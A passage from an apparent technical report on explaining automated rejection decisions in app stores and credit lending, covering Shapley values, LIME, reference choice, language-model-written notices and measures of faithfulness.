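The same problem arises among apps that Google did remove. A careless developer might leave out the link and also break a rule on advertising. The missing link would help predict the removal without causing it, and adding it would not have prevented the removal. In an interview for University of Groningen Library's *Open Access Publication in the Spotlight (January)* (2023), Mohsen said the top reason for removing apps over privacy was failure to comply with the US law on children's online privacy. An app that unlawfully collects children's data would still break that law if its developer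 added a link to a privacy policy.

To find out whether the link itself matters, researchers would have to follow apps whose developers added one and compare them with similar apps whose developers did not. Some of the 91,000 excluded apps might have helped, because they disappeared and came back, perhaps after a repair.

The advice about the link is probably still sound, but the best evidence for it is that Google checks for broken links before review. The other top features have no such support. An importance score has no direction, so a developer who learns that a "Teen" rating counts heavily cannot tell whether it makes removal more or less likely. Adding a website might make a bad app look more like the good ones without making it any better.

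### Removed iPhone apps

A set of removed apps can include both apps that Apple removed and apps that their developers withdrew. In *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store*, Lin (2021) compared daily records of the store from January 2019 to April 2020 and found that 1,033,488 apps had disappeared at least once. The records show when each app was removed but not by whom, and Lin considers it almost impossible to tell Apple's removals from the developers' own.

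Many of these apps look abandoned. About 67% had gone at least a year without an update, and 85% had no user ratings. Developers may have withdrawn apps they no longer maintained, or Apple may have cleared out old ones. The timing suggests that Apple removed at least some of them, because removals peaked about once a month. On one day, 33,173 apps disappeared, compared with a daily average of 2,324.

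About 35% of the removed apps later returned, more than half of them within ten days. Lin infers that most developers fix problems quickly. This is doubtful because a developer who withdraws an app can put the same version back without a new review, so some of the quick returns may have involved no repair.

Two researchers examined 854 removed apps that had recently ranked in the top ten of their category and assigned at least one reason for removal to 722 of them. The most common reason, which applied to 488 apps, was manipulating the app's ranking, for instance with fake reviews. Misleading descriptions and illegal content applied to about 400 each. These are the researchers' inferences from reviews and other public information, not Apple's stated reasons.

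Lin then trained classifiers to tell removed popular apps from popular apps that stayed. The best one reached an AUC of 0.91, and its most important feature was the number of users who had posted duplicate reviews. That number may partly reflect the total number of reviews, since the removed apps averaged 18,355 in the most recent month against 618 for the others. It may also indicate fake reviews, since the share of suspicious reviewers was much higher among the removed apps.

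The privacy-policy link does not appear in Lin's ranking because it was not among the features, so the ranking doesn't contradict the one from Google Play. The two studies covered different stores and different kinds of app, and they gave their models different information. Neither ranking can serve as a general list of why stores remove apps or explain why a store removed a particular app.

### General guidance before submission

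Global importance is more useful before a decision, when a developer preparing an app wants to know which mistakes to check for. In the invented store, the ranking is useful for this because 40% of apps lack a privacy-policy link, and 94% of those would be accepted if their developers added one. The store could reasonably put "include a privacy-policy link" at the top of its instructions, as long as it did not also put it in every rejection letter.

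Global measures also have a firmer statistical basis than local ones. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that most global measures are backed by theory about how their estimates behave as data accumulate, whereas popular local methods such as SHAP and LIME can give weight to features that don't affect the model's output. As a compromise, it proposes dividing the cases into groups and calculating importance separately within each.

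In the invented store, one could rank the features using only the 60% of apps that have a privacy-policy link. Among these, setting P to 0 changes no decisions, while setting N or S to 0 changes 6% of them. This ranking fits the rejected app much better, because it gives the link no importance and keeps the two features that led to the rejection. But it is still an average over a group in which nine out of ten apps were accepted, and it does not show how much of the app's own risk of 3 comes from its new account and how much from its request to read text messages.

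## How reasons for a single decision are calculated

The store needs a local attribution to divide the rejected app's risk of 3 between its new account and its request to read text messages. Getting from the model to a letter takes six steps. The store picks an output of the model to explain, picks a reference to compare the app with, calculates each feature's share of the difference, combines features that belong together, ranks the results, and puts the top few into words. The third step is mostly arithmetic, but the others leave room for judgment, so two lenders with the same model and applicant can send different reasons.

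### The output to explain

A credit model usually produces a probability of default, p. Analysts can explain p itself, but they often convert it to log-odds first:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses log-odds because developers usually fit credit models on that scale and the models tend to be simpler there. Equal changes in probability can produce different changes in log-odds. A rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41.

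If features do not interact and the lender uses a single reference, switching scales changes the size of the attributions but not their order. The order can change if features interact or the lender averages over several references. Averages also depend on the scale. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely cases whose log-odds are 0 and 4. The average of the log-odds is 2, but averaging the probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

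The store could also explain the decision itself, counting a rejection as 1 and an acceptance as 0. Compared with an app that has 0 on all three features, the rejected app differs in N and S. Neither difference alone leads to rejection, so the two features share it equally. Explaining the risk score gives more detail, because a new account adds a point even without the permission.

### The reference

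Every attribution compares the applicant with a reference, so the result depends on the reference used. If Aisha's debt-to-income ratio is 45%, it may explain much of her bad score when she is compared with a borrower whose ratio is 20%, but almost none of it when she is compared with one whose ratio is 44%.

US law leaves the comparison largely to the lender. The CFPB's comment on Regulation B offers two example methods, which suit scoring systems that award points for each factor. In the first, the lender calculates the average points on each factor for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. The reasons are the factors on which the rejected applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method uses the averages of all applicants instead. A lender may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either example.

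The order of the reasons can depend on which group the applicant is compared with. Suppose a rejected applicant has 10 points for income and 30 for payment history. If applicants who barely passed average 25 and 35, she is 15 points short of them on income and 5 short on payment history, so income comes first. If all applicants average 20 and 45, she is 10 short of that average on income and 15 short on payment history, so payment history comes first.

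Nair and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, discuss several other references. They describe a common practice of setting every feature at or near its maximum within the range that leads to approval, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Another option is the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest changes that would have led to approval. But the boundary is an estimate, and a lender may struggle to explain why it compared each customer with a different point. A lender can also look for the closest point while varying only the features that applicants can change more easily.

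Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with an approved reference close to the decision boundary. A notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should show the applicant where the application fell short. SHAP's usual reference, an average over all applicants, fits that purpose less well. At a lender that rejects most people, the average score may itself be a failing one, and the attributions would then explain only why this applicant scored below another failing score.

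### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which replaces the classifier near one case with a simple linear model. The method creates many altered copies of the case by switching off random selections of its features. It runs each copy through the classifier and then looks for the linear model g that best matches the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

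Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy z of the case x, and M is the number of features. Each zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if not. D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME lets only a fixed number of features have nonzero weights. In 2016, with 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

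A LIME weight estimates how much a feature adds to the output near the case, assuming the classifier is roughly linear there. For the rejected app, P is already 0, so there are only four possible copies. Their risks are 3 with both N and S, 1 with N alone, 0 with S alone and 0 with neither. If all four copies count equally, N gets a weight of 2 and S gets 1. If σ is so small that the copy with neither feature hardly counts, N gets 3 and S gets 2. These last two weights add up to 5, which is more than the app's risk of 3, and the linear model predicts an impossible risk of −2 for an app with neither feature.

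The store's rule does not determine the right value of σ. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for credit notices because the approved reference may be far from the rejected applicant, and a linear model that fits well around one of them may not fit the region between them.

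### Shapley values

Shapley values start from the difference between two scores and divide it up completely. The idea comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on how players in a cooperative game should share what they gain together. In credit scoring, the features take the place of the players. Start with the reference and switch its features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the score. The effect of a switch can depend on which features have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order:

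φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out feature i. |T| is the number of features in T, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are set to the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

The formula does not settle what to do with the features outside T, which need some value before the model can produce a score. In baseline Shapley, they keep the values of one reference case r:

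v(T) = f(features in T from x, all others from r)

The attributions then add up exactly to f(x) − f(r). Other versions use averages.

| Version | How it fills in the features outside T | Meaning of a feature's number |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | With the values of one reference case | Its share of the difference from that case |
| Marginal | With the values of many reference cases in turn, then averages the outputs | Its share of the difference from their average score |
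| Conditional | With values typical of people who match the applicant on the features in T | Its share of the difference from the average score, including what it reveals about other features |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and defined it with the conditional version. It also proposed making the calculation feasible by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal version. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name SHAP alone which version a lender used. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but notes that analysts usually have to estimate how the features depend on each other.

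Researchers still disagree about which version is best. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the baseline and marginal versions overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the patterns in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue the opposite in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten available features. Baseline Shapley gave the other seven features attributions of zero, while the conditional version gave them non-zero attributions because they were correlated with features the model used.

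This objection to the conditional version is serious for a US credit notice, because the lender may name only factors that the system scored. If a model ignores an applicant's postcode but uses income, which is correlated with it, the conditional version could list the postcode as a reason. An analyst studying discrimination might want to know about that correlation, but the postcode was not a reason for the refusal.

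Supporters of SHAP often cite Lundberg and Lee's proof that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the attributions add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes the feature count for more. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that this doesn't single out one method, since each way of filling in values for the features left out of a calculation produces its own set of Shapley values.

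The methods agree on a simple points system, where each factor adds points independently of the others. A factor's baseline Shapley value is then the difference between the applicant's points and the reference applicant's points for that factor. The regulator's first example method uses these differences, averaged over reference applicants who barely passed. Shapley values extend that method to models in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

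A Shapley value does not estimate how much a feature reveals about an applicant's true risk. In simulated credit data, Sudjianto and Burakov found that credit cards and similar revolving debt accounted for an average of 0.42 log-odds units of the gap between rejected applicants and those who narrowly passed. Once the rest of a person's record was known, the same information raised the estimated risk of default by an average of only 0.19 log-odds units, because much of it could already be inferred from late payments and recent credit applications.

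### One app against several references

The calculation for the invented store can be done by hand. It starts from an accepted app with 0 on every feature and switches it to the rejected app's values one feature at a time. If N changes first, it adds 1 and S then adds 2. If S changes first, it adds nothing and N then adds 3. Averaging the two orders gives N a value of 2 and S a value of 1. The table shows the results of the same calculation starting from two other accepted apps, and from the average of all submitted apps, using the shares given earlier.

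| Reference (P, N, S) | Risk of reference | Difference to explain | P | N | S | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | New account |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Permission to read text messages |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | New account |
| Average of all submitted apps | 1.62 | 1.38 | −1.2 | 1.54 | 1.04 | New account |

The model and the app are the same in every row, but the first reason changes, and in two rows one of the two features drops out. The numbers in each row are correct for that row's reference app. The app (0, 0, 0) is typical of accepted apps, about 60% of which look like it. The app (0, 1, 0) comes closest to the threshold, so a store that followed the regulator's first example would compare with it and name only the permission. A store that compared with (0, 0, 1) would not mention the permission, because that app requests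 it too. Since the store picks the reference, it has some control over which reason the developer sees.

The values also differ from the effect of changing one feature. Measured against (0, 0, 0), N gets 2, although the risk would fall by 3 if the account were not new. N gets less because Shapley's method splits the two points that N and S produce together equally between them.

Real models have more features and references, but their reasons can still depend on which references are used. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records for five separate sets of 300,000 applicants and trained a model on part of each set. The model rejected the riskiest 20%, and the researchers calculated reasons for 400 rejected applicants per set. They compared each applicant first with 50 random people who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrowly passing people whom the model's trees treated most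 like the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. When the researchers kept the references fixed and replaced the model with the true risk formula, it changed for only about 7%, so in this simulation the choice of reference affected the leading reason more than the model's errors did.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly chosen references also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half of them had ever paid late. Late payments were therefore the top reason for rejection, at 1.87 log-odds units, and revolving credit counted slightly in the applicant's favour. The similar references had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, the applicant's top reason was revolving credit, at 1.14, and late payments fell to 0.61. The researchers picked this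 case because the change was unusually large. Still, everyone in both comparison groups had narrowly passed, so a lender could defend using either group under the regulator's first example.

### Related features and the Wells Fargo procedure

Credit files often contain several measures of the same thing. For example, a person's card balance and credit limit determine their utilisation, the share of the limit in use. If an analyst changes utilisation to the reference's value but leaves the balance and limit alone, the model scores a record that no applicant could have. Correlated features cause a milder version of this problem, as they do when an analyst shuffles them to measure global importance.

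Nair and colleagues treat related features as one, switching their values together. Their procedure compares the log-odds for the rejected applicant with those for an approved reference profile, then uses baseline Shapley to divide the difference among groups of features. The groups with the largest shares become the reasons. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

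To demonstrate the method, Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten features and trained a neural network to predict default. They set the rejection threshold at a default probability of 25%. They set each feature of the reference profile to its 75th percentile, which gave the profile a default probability of 1.6%. This is far below the threshold, so the profile is not the kind of reference Shanklin and colleagues favour.

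One of the two rejected applicants had a default probability of 85.8%. The table gives each feature's share of the difference in log-odds from the reference, leaving out features with very small shares.

| Feature | Share on its own | Group | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days overdue | 31.3% | Late payments | 75.7% |
| Total amount overdue | 28.9% | Late payments | (same group) |
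| Accounts 60 days overdue | 16.6% | Late payments | (same group) |
| Age of oldest credit account | 26.5% | Credit age | 30.2% |
| Total balance | −3.4% | Balances | −5.5% |

If a lender ranked the features separately and sent the top four, three of the reasons would be about late payments. Grouping the features would give two distinct reasons, late payments and a short credit history. For the other applicant, whose default probability was 29.4%, credit age accounted for 59.4% of the difference and the group of recent credit inquiries for 36.2%. Measured separately, inquiries over 12 months accounted for 31.2% and inquiries over 24 months for only 5.7%. Nair and colleagues suspect that this split may reflect the correlation between the two measures more than their real importance.

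Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's value generally differs from the sum of the values that SHAP software gives to its members. In the example above, the values of the applicant's two balance measures add up to −0.17 log-odds units when the method switches the measures separately, but the pair gets −0.33 when the method switches them together.

Grouping also makes reasons less specific. If "revolving credit" has a large share, the lender still can't tell whether to write that the balance is too high or the limit too low. If the invented store put N and S in one group, that group would get the whole difference of 3 against (0, 0, 0). Nobody would have to decide how to split the two points that the features produce together, but the developer would receive a vaguer reason. A lender's choice of groups can also determine the ranking, since a broad group's total includes more features.

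### Ranking the results

A reason for a rejection has to be something that counted against the applicant, so the lender should rank only the features that made the score worse. Many descriptions of SHAP rank features by the size of their attribution and ignore the sign. When the app in the invented store is compared with the average submitted app, ranking by size would put the privacy-policy link second, ahead of the permission, because 1.2 is larger than 1.04, even though the app has a link and the link lowered its risk.

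A rejection letter can baffle the applicant even when the factors have the right signs and are ranked correctly. The applicant with the overdue account had a credit history of more than 24 years, yet the age of that history was the second-largest factor against the applicant when the comparison used the randomly chosen references. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed their example so that, among people who use much of their credit, those with a long credit history are riskier. A US lender that used such a model would still have to disclose the factor if it was a principal reason.

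Nair and colleagues want developers to prevent such reasons when they build the model. They want credit models to follow obvious rules, for instance that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. They also object to models whose scores jump, such as tree models, because two nearly identical applicants can then fall on opposite sides of the threshold with no sensible difference to give as the reason.

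### Putting reasons into words

The simplest way to write the letter is to attach a prepared phrase, which the credit industry calls a reason code, to each feature or group. The invented store would need only three. Prepared phrases are easy to check, but they leave out almost everything in the calculation, including the size of each share and the reference.

Researchers have recently tried language models as a replacement. The software passes the attributions and the applicant's details to the model, which writes a few sentences of prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, note that an applicant cannot be expected to interpret a SHAP value such as +0.135, and that earlier studies found lay readers preferred the prose. In their example, which uses an applicant from an old German credit dataset, the generated text describes the 48-month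 loan period as "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants".

That sentence is far more informative than "length of loan", but its average for approved applicants did not come from the attribution. The researchers had put such averages into the prompt separately. According to their description of the method, they did not calculate the SHAP values against approved applicants, so the sentence may combine an attribution based on one reference with an average from another. A reader would naturally assume that the model had made the comparison.

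Some generated explanations include unsupported predictions. In a sample dialogue in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), the inputs for a rejected loan applicant include an income of $28,000 and its SHAP value. According to the generated explanation, with an income of around $50,000 the contribution "might shift closer to 0 or above". Nothing in the inputs shown supports that figure. Someone would have to run the lending model with the higher income to check it, and an applicant could easily mistake it for a target set by the lender.

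A language model can also get the direction of a reason wrong, even when its prompt gives the correct signs. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from 32,581 loan applications and used a small language model, phi-2, to put its reasons into words. In the prompt, they listed the four main factors with their signs and told phi-2 to name at least three features and avoid numbers. In one case they audited, phi-2 described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it. This is a single case with an old model of 2.7 billion parameters, so we can't use it to estimate how often such errors occur.

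Pratama and Tseng averaged the attributions from SHAP and LIME, which only partly agreed. The two methods' lists of the ten most important features shared eight on average, but two random lists of ten would share about six, because the model had only 17 inputs. The methods agreed much less on the order of importance. Applicant income raised the predicted risk in about half of the cases and lowered it in the other half, so it is easy to write a plausible reason that gets the direction of income's effect wrong.

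Van den Bulck and colleagues also tested larger models. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education, and had five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral explain the results. Particular feature values led the models to make plausible but false statements. Because those values were more common in some social groups, the accuracy of the explanations differed between groups. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

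A second problem appeared when the prompt disclosed a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Although the classifiers had not used these characteristics, the language models gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively, in line with historical discrimination or common stereotypes. Leaving the characteristic out of the prompt removed most of this effect. A lender whose classifier does not use sex could therefore still send worse letters to women if the software that writes the letters is given the applicant's sex.

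A short explanation can also leave out a reason. Suppose an app in the invented store has a 1 on all three features. The missing privacy-policy link is enough for a rejection, and so is the combination of the new account and the permission. An explanation that named only the link would be true, but the developer could add the link and be rejected again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates explanations of denied requests, varies the prompt on this point. One version asks for two to four sentences on why the system denied the request, and another adds an instruction to name every cause, "not only one".

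*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compares using a language model to put a given ranking of features into words with using one to produce the ranking itself. It concludes that lenders should use language models for the wording and leave the ranking to methods that an auditor can check. US lenders' duty to give accurate reasons supports the same conclusion, since a language model can produce a plausible ranking that doesn't reflect what the classifier scored.

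The wording then needs its own check, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automates one. After one language model writes the text, a second extracts the rank, direction and value that the text gives for each feature and compares them with the SHAP table. If they differ, the first model receives corrections and rewrites the passage. This would probably have caught phi-2's reversed signs. It might still miss an invented income target, because the text could give the applicant's actual income and its direction correctly. The check also doesn't test the SHAP table itself, so a text can pass even if the table misdescribes the classifier.

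## How to test whether stated reasons match the model

A rejection letter can be clear and plausible and still misdescribe the classifier. To check, someone has to change the model's inputs and see what happens to the score. This tests faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Applicants can rarely run such a test because they cannot query the model, so the lender, a regulator or an outside auditor has to do it. They can choose from many measures of faithfulness, which sometimes rank the same two explanations differently.

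### Three measures of faithfulness

All three measures need a score s that rises as the case for rejection gets stronger, such as the risk in the invented app store. Let x be the rejected case and R the set of features that the letter names. To remove a feature, the tester gives it its reference value. Then:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

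Sufficiency is how much the score falls when every feature except the named ones is replaced with a reference value, so a low figure is good. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when the named features are replaced instead, so a high figure is good. According to Shanklin and colleagues, both measures come from research on text classifiers, where the tester deletes words instead of substituting reference values.

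These two measures depend only on which features the letter names. Infidelity also tests the numbers behind the letter:

infidelity = average of (φ₁I₁ + … + φ_M I_M − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and I is a set of changes to the inputs, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. The sum is the fall in the score predicted from the attributions, and the term in square brackets is the fall that actually occurs. A lower figure means the two match more closely.

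The invented store's rejected app has a new account (N) and asks to read text messages (S), which gives it a risk of 3. With an app that has 0 on every feature as the reference, the measures are easy to calculate:

| Features named | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| New account | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Permission to read text messages | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
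| Both | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

If the store may give only one reason, the new account does better on both measures. A letter with both reasons gets the best possible result on each measure.

Infidelity is less conclusive, because which explanation scores better depends on which changes the tester tries. The Shapley values for this app were 2 for N and 1 for S, while LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gave 3 and 2. If the tester switches off one feature at a time, the risk falls by 3 without N and by 2 without S. The LIME weights predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while that of the Shapley values is 1. If the tester switches off both features together, the risk falls by 3. The Shapley values predict this exactly, while the LIME weights predict a fall of 5 and have an infidelity of 4.

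### How the measures can disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict when a model has more than one sufficient reason for the same decision. The app in the invented store with a 1 on all three features is again an example, with a rejection scored as 1 and an acceptance as 0. A letter that names only the missing privacy-policy link has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible, because the store would reject the app for that alone. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible, because the store would still reject the app if the link were added.

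Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four yes-or-no features, A to D, and a full score of 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, removing B alone by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. The score is 1 when only A and B remain, 7 with only B and C, 6 with only C and D, and 5 with only A and D. The table compares three sets of attributions, using the top two features from each as the reasons. To measure infidelity, the tester removes one feature at a time.

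| Attributions to A, B, C, D | Reasons | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations does best on one measure. The attributions in the top row correctly give the effect of removing each feature, but A and B alone produce almost no score. C and D alone produce a lower score than B and C do, but removing C and D reduces the score more than removing B and C, because only A and B remain. A developer who reported only the most favourable measure could present any of the three as the most faithful.

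### What a reason claims about the model

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete standard. It requires an accurate claim about the model, but a list of features is not a definite claim. "New account and text-message permission" could mean that these features were enough for the rejection, that the rejection depended on them, or that they contributed the largest shares of the risk. A tester must therefore specify what the explanation is taken to mean, which comparisons would test that meaning, and how to combine the results.

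The paper rewrites eight published measures in these terms. Some check whether attributions predict changes in the score, some whether the score moves when the tester alters the named features, and others whether the score is preserved when only those features remain. All eight judge an explanation against the model's scores, so in the researchers' view they share one idea of accuracy. But they measure different quantities, so more data would not bring them into agreement. The argument covers only measures that query a fixed model, not tests that retrain the model without the named features.

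If the measures capture different things, the choice between them has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. For a US credit notice, Shanklin and colleagues consider the notice's form, its purpose and the rules on its content. These favour a reference near the approval threshold, as the previous section explained, but they don't settle how to treat features that work together.

In the paper's example of a rejected borrower, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley's method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to the short history and the high utilisation, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting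 either of the named factors. If the bank had the wrong utilisation on file, the notice would not prompt the borrower to check it.

The measures also disagree about this borrower. The four factors add 9.5 in total, and three possible notices compare as follows:

| Two reasons named | Sum of their Shapley values | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
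| Delinquency and high utilisation | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

Sufficiency supports the Shapley notice. Comprehensiveness favours the notice with utilisation in it, because removing utilisation also cancels the effect of the short history.

Shanklin and colleagues also give a counterexample to ranking factors by how much the score falls when each is corrected alone. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is adverse, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give both factors zero and leave them out of the notice, however large the penalty was. Shapley's method would split the penalty between them. An auditor who wants to catch both kinds of problem has to change features one at a time and in combination.

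The same paper contains a warning about circular tests. It shows that the procedure of Nair and colleagues, which names the factors with the largest Shapley values, is equivalent to maximising one measure of faithfulness. That measure is calculated by replacing random groups of factors with their reference values and correlating the fall in the score with the share of the notice's factors in each group. If the groups are weighted as they are in the procedure, the notice with the highest correlation is always the one the procedure selects. A high mark on this measure would therefore confirm that the lender had done the arithmetic correctly, but would not be independent evidence that Shapley values are the right basis for the reasons.

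Interactions are also hard to describe to borrowers. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy overview by a US nonprofit research centre, describes a hypothetical model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage balance is high. A notice disclosing this combination would be more precise, but borrowers might take it as advice to pay down the mortgage first, even if that meant missing payments on other loans.

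### Tests of credit explanation tools

Nobody has a list of a real credit model's true reasons to compare with a tool's output. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tools with each other and with features picked at random in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the technical study behind the FinRegLab overview. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of US consumers to build four models that predict default. A logistic regression and a small neural network used a limited number of features, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used hundreds.

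The researchers counted an applicant as rejected if the predicted probability of default was above 10%. They drew 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model rejected and asked for four reasons for each rejection. The reasons came from five companies that sell explanation tools and from four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

Two tests checked the reasons against the model. The nearest-neighbour test matched each rejected applicant with another person in the data who was as similar as possible on the four named features. If the model accepted many of these neighbours, something other than the named features must have mattered. This resembles a test of sufficiency, because the named features stay the same while the others vary. The perturbation test changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. This is closer to a test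 of comprehensiveness.

The table gives average results for the four SHAP tools that named the features with the largest adverse values, for the three LIME tools and for random features. Changes in the probability of default are in percentage points.

| Source of the four features | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: change in default probability | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: change in default probability |
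|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest adverse values | 4% | −4 | 9% | −7 |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 18% | −12 |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools reliably identified features related to the rejection. The features they named always did better than random features, and also did better than the features most closely correlated with them. LIME was barely better than chance. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of the attribution and ignored its sign. With the worse of the two, the model accepted 24% of the neighbours. This supports the previous section's advice to rank only features that counted against the applicant.

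For logistic regression, SHAP did better than LIME on the nearest-neighbour test but worse on the perturbation test, so which tool looks better depends on the test. LIME's improvement is not surprising, since it approximates the classifier with a linear model and a logistic regression is linear in the log-odds. A lender with a simple model could defend either tool, depending on what it meant by its reasons.

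On the complex models, changing the four features that the best SHAP tools named brought only about 13% of the rejected applicants below the 10% threshold. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to the hundreds of features in those models, each with a small weight, and partly to applicants who were far above the threshold. The result shows that four separate features may explain little of a complex model's score, but it doesn't show that the tools named the wrong features.

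The nearest-neighbour test is easier to pass because real people who match on four features tend to match on related ones too. Someone with the same number of payments 30 days late probably has a similar record of payments 60 days late. A tool may therefore do well by finding the right group of features, even if it doesn't identify which of them the model used. That may be enough for a notice that says "late payments", but not for a borrower who wants to know which entry to check.

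Grouping related features also affects how much tools agree. On the complex models, when two of the better SHAP tools each named four features for the same applicant, an average of 1.8 matched. For two LIME tools, the average was 0.3. When the researchers sorted features into 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the SHAP average rose to 2.3. FinRegLab cites this as a reason to group related features in notices, but part of the rise is automatic because two lists are more likely to match when there are fewer categories.

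The study has limits that matter to an auditor. A tool can beat random features without finding the principal reasons. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names, so nobody could test the step from features to the wording of a notice. The models had also been tested and revised much less than a lender's own. FinRegLab adds that no tool did best across all the regulatory tasks in the project, which included checks for discrimination and for changing economic conditions.

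### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Testing an explanation against the model takes more work than comparing two explanations, and many studies have only compared explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed data scientists about conflicting explanations, then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed. In a follow-up study, data scientists tended to choose between them by ad hoc rules of thumb.

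In an earlier study, *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) measured the problem in Android apps, a setting close to the invented store. They combined five collections of malware with 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and trained random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, on 295 yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests. They then explained the results with SHAP, LIME and three less common methods, Anchor, LORE and LEMNA. For one app that the classifier flagged as malware, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

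To compare two lists of features, the researchers calculated:

overlap = 2 × number of shared features / total length of both lists

This measure is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The average overlap between the five methods was below 0.3 on every dataset. That is low but far above chance, since two random lists of five features out of 295 would overlap by about 0.02 on average. The average includes methods that did badly on the study's other tests, so it understates how well the better ones agree.

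Disagreement alone does not prove that any of the methods is unfaithful. As the previous section showed, two attributions can differ and both be correct when they compare the case with different references.

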